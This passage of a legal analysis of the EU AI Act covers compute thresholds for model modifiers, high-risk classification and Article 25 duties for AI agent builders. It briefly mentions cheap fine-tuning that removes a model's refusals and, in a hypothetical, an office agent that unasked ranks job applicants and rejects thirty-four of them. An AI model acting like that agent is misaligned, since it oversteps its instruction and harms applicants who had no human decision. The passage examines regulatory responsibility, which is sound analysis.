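The proposal set the one-third threshold for modifiers at a third of the fixed threshold for classifying models, rather than a third of the compute used to train the particular model. Under the proposal, the builder in the worked example would have crossed the threshold for the 100-billion-parameter model after about 5 billion tokens instead of 33 trillion, so the week of training on 64 chips would have made it a model provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, overlooks this difference and treats the threshold as unchanged.

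Industry groups mostly wanted modifiers to be exempt unless their changes made a model broadly more capable. AFME accepted compute as the best available measure of how much a firm has modified a model, but not of how general the model is. It wanted the Commission to treat fine-tuning for narrow tasks as ordinary deployer activity. It thought a modifier should become a provider only if it significantly expands the range of tasks the model can perform or the kinds of input and output the model supports.

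The BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, called the compute threshold arbitrary. It wanted modifiers to become providers only if their changes significantly increased the model's core capabilities and risks. Its example was a company that adjusts a model to filter emails. The final guidelines partly meet this objection, because a model that is competent only at filtering emails is not a GPAI model, however much compute went into it.

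*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supported compute as an imperfect measure for now but asked for an optional test based on capabilities. It objected most strongly to adding the compute used for the original training to the compute used for the modification. Under that rule, a small firm could make a minor change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP and become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Firms might avoid small safety improvements to stay under the limit. The paper also noted that, under the draft code of practice, model companies would disclose their training compute to the authorities but not to the firms modifying their models.

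FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, doubted in its submission *GPAI Consultation* that the compute measure was practical, because the necessary figures may be unavailable and it is hard to know what to include.

The Commission dropped the addition rule for small modifications and introduced the substitute thresholds for firms that don't know the original figure. It didn't adopt a separate capability test. The final text requires a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which resembles what the BSA wanted, but compute is still the criterion for identifying such a change.

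### Is compute a good measure of change?

One objection to the one-third test is that it measures the compute used for a modification, not the modification's effect. A short fine-tuning run that taught a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would use very little compute and could make the model far more dangerous. A good planning loop with access to a browser and a code interpreter uses no training compute, yet it may let a model complete tasks it could only describe before.

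The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early analysis of such rules, warned that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability level. If compute is an unreliable guide to what a whole model can do, it is probably a worse guide to the effect of a small change.

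The main reply is that a better test would burden developers who build on existing models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to let the "vast majority" of them do so without excessive burdens. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many EU businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own. A small firm can check a compute threshold with one multiplication, but to check a capability threshold it would have to test the model before and after every change. The AI Office also considered the available benchmarks too immature for reliable classification. Even the position paper that asked for a capability option acknowledged that benchmarks go out of date quickly.

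Much depends on whether someone else is responsible for modifications that take little compute. The European Commission argues that the developer of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. This implies that the developer should consider the effects of smaller modifications, which is reasonable for well-known techniques and common tools that it can test. The argument is weaker for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw the copies when someone finds a new way to misuse them. If the original model has no systemic risk, Chapter V doesn't require anyone to assess smaller modifications. That leaves only the rules on systems, which depend largely on what the finished product is for.

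The compute threshold may also be less firm than it looks. In its FAQ, the European Commission says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its guidelines, the same threshold is only "indicative", and every case needs its own assessment. A firm that used little compute to strip the safeguards from a systemic-risk model could cite the FAQ to argue that it had not become a provider, but the Commission could answer that the firm had significantly changed the systemic risk, which is the underlying test.

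The Commission's approach seems right for ordinary agent builders, who would gain little from documenting a model they have barely changed. But it is a poor way to find the few modifications that are dangerous despite using little compute. The Commission expects more firms to cross the threshold as they use more compute to modify models, and says it may change its approach. A builder that trains its agent's model on a large scale should therefore keep a record of its compute use from the start.

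## Deciding whether the builder is a provider of a high-risk system

A builder that leaves the model's parameters alone can still end up with the heaviest duties in the Act, because the high-risk rules apply to systems and mostly depend on what a system is for. If it builds its own system on a bare model, it is that system's provider from the start under Article 3(3), and Article 6 determines whether the system is high-risk. A firm that takes over a finished system from another company may instead become a high-risk provider under Article 25(1). The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page gives three ways for this to happen:

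- The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a GPAI system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

In all three situations in Article 25, the firm becomes "a provider of a high-risk AI system", with the duties in Article 16. None of them makes it a provider of the model or makes Chapter V apply. Whether a firm has become a model provider depends on other tests, chiefly the one-third compute test. A builder that starts selling its agent to recruiters therefore hasn't changed its position on the model, and heavily retraining a model doesn't by itself make a firm's product high-risk.

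### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment under the laws in Annex I. Office software rarely qualifies, but an agent that runs equipment might, even if its builder only wants to save energy. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions a system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, where a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion.

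Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a system that works in one of these areas is covered only if its specific use is listed. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Its part on Annex III classifies a tool that helps job-seekers tailor their CVs as not high-risk because the candidate controls it, whereas a tool that scores the same CVs for the employer is high-risk.

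Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do have an Annex III use. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter;
- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

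The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. In recruitment, it would exempt a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or schedules interviews. It would not exempt one that scores, ranks or shortlists applicants. A system that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and qualifications, but not if it works out the qualifications itself. A system is not exempt merely because a human makes the final decision.

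A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can disagree with the provider's assessment, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

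### Agents sold for every purpose

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the builder of the office agent could make it high-risk by advertising it for any office task, even without mentioning recruitment, credit or education. The European Commission writes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

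DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), another law firm's commentary, concludes that paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" against broadly marketed products. The provider can rebut it only by excluding high-risk uses clearly and coherently in all its documents. DLA Piper thinks this may be difficult, since many providers of general-purpose products explicitly advertise them for HR, recruitment or legal research. Freshfields gives the paragraph a weaker reading, in which the purpose of such a system "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. DLA Piper's reading is closer to the text, because the draft uses "will" rather than "may".

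DLA Piper also says that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which the intended purpose comes from the provider's own materials. A customer can take on a provider's duties by changing the intended purpose, but the customer doesn't set the original purpose.

The Commission's position on disclaimers is well supported, because sales materials also count towards a system's intended purpose under Article 3(12). Its treatment of providers who say nothing about high-risk use is more doubtful. Article 25(2) exempts the original provider of a system from certain duties if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, which implies that a system may not be high-risk even if its provider hasn't ruled that use out. Under paragraph 12, a versatile product whose provider kept silent would usually be high-risk already, so Article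 25(1)(c) would apply in far fewer cases. Foreseeability can't settle the matter either, because the draft accepts that reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor.

The draft could still change. Consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Freshfields expected another round of stakeholder comments first. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have published the final version or the separate guidelines on Article 25 that it announced in a footnote to the draft. Until it does, a builder that doesn't want a high-risk product should name the uses it excludes and repeat the exclusion in its instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documentation.

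### Several agents with one purpose

A builder might divide recruitment among several agents to avoid the high-risk class, with one extracting facts from CVs, another scoring them and a third writing to the candidates. The European Commission would treat them as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Parts that would be exempt on their own then lose the exemption. The law firm Arthur Cox says this is meant to prevent circumvention.

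A component that only schedules interviews could stay outside the high-risk system if it is separable and doesn't feed or structure outputs that influence the decision.

Another paragraph of the draft goes further. It denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that these must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would make a harmless CV-filing tool high-risk merely because it was part of an agent. The omission is probably an editing mistake, because the paragraph also cites a passage about a different subject.

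### Recruiting tools, office assistants and agents that drift

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies Article 25(1)(c) to a chat-style GPAI system that its provider did not market as high-risk. Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. The series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents. The members' involvement matters when weighing Schnurr's warning against low thresholds, because companies that sell general-purpose AI products would benefit from a narrow reading of the high-risk rules.

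Schnurr's easiest case is a company that licenses the chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends a job description and a batch of CVs to the system in a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr finds that the company becomes a high-risk provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the chat system's purpose, though not its technology. The company could also be said to have built a new system and to be its provider under Article 3(3). Its duties are the same on either reading, but it is entitled to the original provider's help under Article 25(2) only on Schnurr's reading.

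In a harder case, a company gives the chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves but use it to summarise CVs, and some have it systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose, and he worries that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary customers into providers.

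Under the Commission's draft, a summary that only restates facts looks preparatory, while a comparison that influences the shortlist looks like an evaluation. It is less clear when the habits of a few employees mean that their employer has changed the system's purpose. An instruction from the head of HR to compare all candidates this way would be much better evidence of such a change than one recruiter doing it as a shortcut.

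Paragraph 12 could also shift responsibility from the employer to the assistant's provider. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that nobody has yet classified as high-risk. If the assistant counts as high-risk from the start because the provider sold it for every purpose, an employer that uses it on CVs is only a deployer.

The most important case for agent builders is one in which nobody chooses the high-risk use. Suppose the provider adds tools and planning to the chat system, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems. A manager then tells the agent to clear a shared mailbox. The agent finds forty job applications, picks the six best and sends the other candidates a rejection.

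Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) a poor fit for this kind of behaviour. It covers firms that modify a system's intended purpose, but here the effective purpose emerges from what the agent does, not from anyone's decision to deploy it for recruitment. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare the new behaviour with, because the product wasn't high-risk.

Schnurr seems to be right. In the mailbox example, the manager gave an ordinary instruction and modified nothing. If the provider had sold the agent without limits on its use, paragraph 12 would make the provider responsible, which is perhaps the best practical argument for that paragraph. If the provider had consistently excluded recruitment, it is hard to identify anyone as the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent rejected thirty-four people. A builder can make this outcome less likely by having the agent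 stop and ask a human when it comes across job applications. Schnurr wants the AI Office to clarify who should be responsible in such cases.

### Changing a high-risk agent after launch

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. If another firm made the change, that firm becomes the provider.

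Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. He thinks these changes together are probably a substantial modification. He is less sure about smaller changes, such as retraining the system on the last twelve months of applications or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings.

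The vendor might also replace the underlying GPAI model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy, which could happen several times a year for an agent builder. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so the builder has good reason to include planned model upgrades in that assessment and specify the tests each new version must pass. Similarly, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

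Schnurr lists new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance, but these do not count towards the compute test for model providers. A builder could therefore repeatedly create what the law regards as a new high-risk system without ever becoming the provider of the model inside it. Many small updates could also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for this, but recognises that it would add to the compliance burden.

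### What suppliers have to hand over

When a firm becomes a high-risk provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help the new one. As amended in 2026, Article 25(2) specifies that this help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
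- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single clear statement might be enough. However, under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the same statement might not keep the original provider's own product out of the high-risk class if the provider's advertising suggests high-risk uses.

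Article 25(4) matters more to the builder of the office agent, because it applies to every provider of a high-risk system, however it became one, and to its suppliers. The provider must have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes it uses in the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to this list of supplied items, so Article 25(4) now clearly covers a company that supplies a model through an API. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers.

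Third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the need for an agreement, but the exemption excludes GPAI models. A builder can therefore use an open-source agent library without an agreement with its developers, but still needs one with the developer of any open-source GPAI model it downloads. This could be awkward when thousands of firms download the same model and never speak to its developer. Standard terms published alongside the licence may be the only practical answer.

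Schnurr, who wrote before the amendment became law, points out that Article 25(4) has no exception like the one in Article 25(2). A supplier that has forbidden high-risk use might therefore still have to assist a firm that ignores the ban. The amended text doesn't resolve this. A court might well be reluctant to help a builder that is breaking its contract, and builders shouldn't count on the supplier's assistance either way. The Act also doesn't appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may not know that anyone needs its help.

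### The office agent as a recruitment product

Suppose the builder now sells the office agent for screening job applicants. The agent reads CVs, ranks the candidates against the job description and invites the best ones to an interview.

Article 3(3) makes the builder the provider of this system, so Article 25 isn't needed. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The exemption in Article 6(3) is unavailable because the agent ranks people and because evaluating applicants using their personal data is profiling. This is true even if a recruiter approves every shortlist.

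Other ways of selling or using the agent lead to different results:

| Situation | High-risk? | High-risk provider |
|---|---|---|
| The builder sells it for ranking applicants | Yes | The builder |
| A recruitment agency resells that product under its own name | Yes | The agency, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| The builder sells it only for organising CVs in a database, without evaluating anyone | Probably not | Nobody, but the builder must document and register the exemption |
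| The builder sells it for any office task and excludes nothing | Yes under paragraph 12, but a court might disagree | The builder |
| The builder consistently excludes high-risk uses, but a customer sets it up to rank applicants | Yes | The customer |
| The builder consistently excludes high-risk uses, but the agent ranks applicants unasked | Unclear | Unclear |

From 2 December 2027, the builder of the recruitment product will need risk and quality management systems, data governance, detailed technical documentation and logs. It must design the agent so that humans can oversee it, and make it accurate and robust. It must also complete a conformity assessment, register the agent in the EU database, give its customers instructions and monitor the agent after launch.

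Technical standards should eventually make this easier, because under the Act a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had come out by then.

The builder can do much of the work alone. It can use test CVs to check whether the ranking disadvantages women or older applicants, and design the screen on which a recruiter overrides the result. But it can't inspect the model's training data or stop the model company from withdrawing a version. The builder's written agreement with that company under Article 25(4) should therefore cover known weaknesses of the model, access for testing, and enough notice of each update to retest the agent before the company withdraws the old version.
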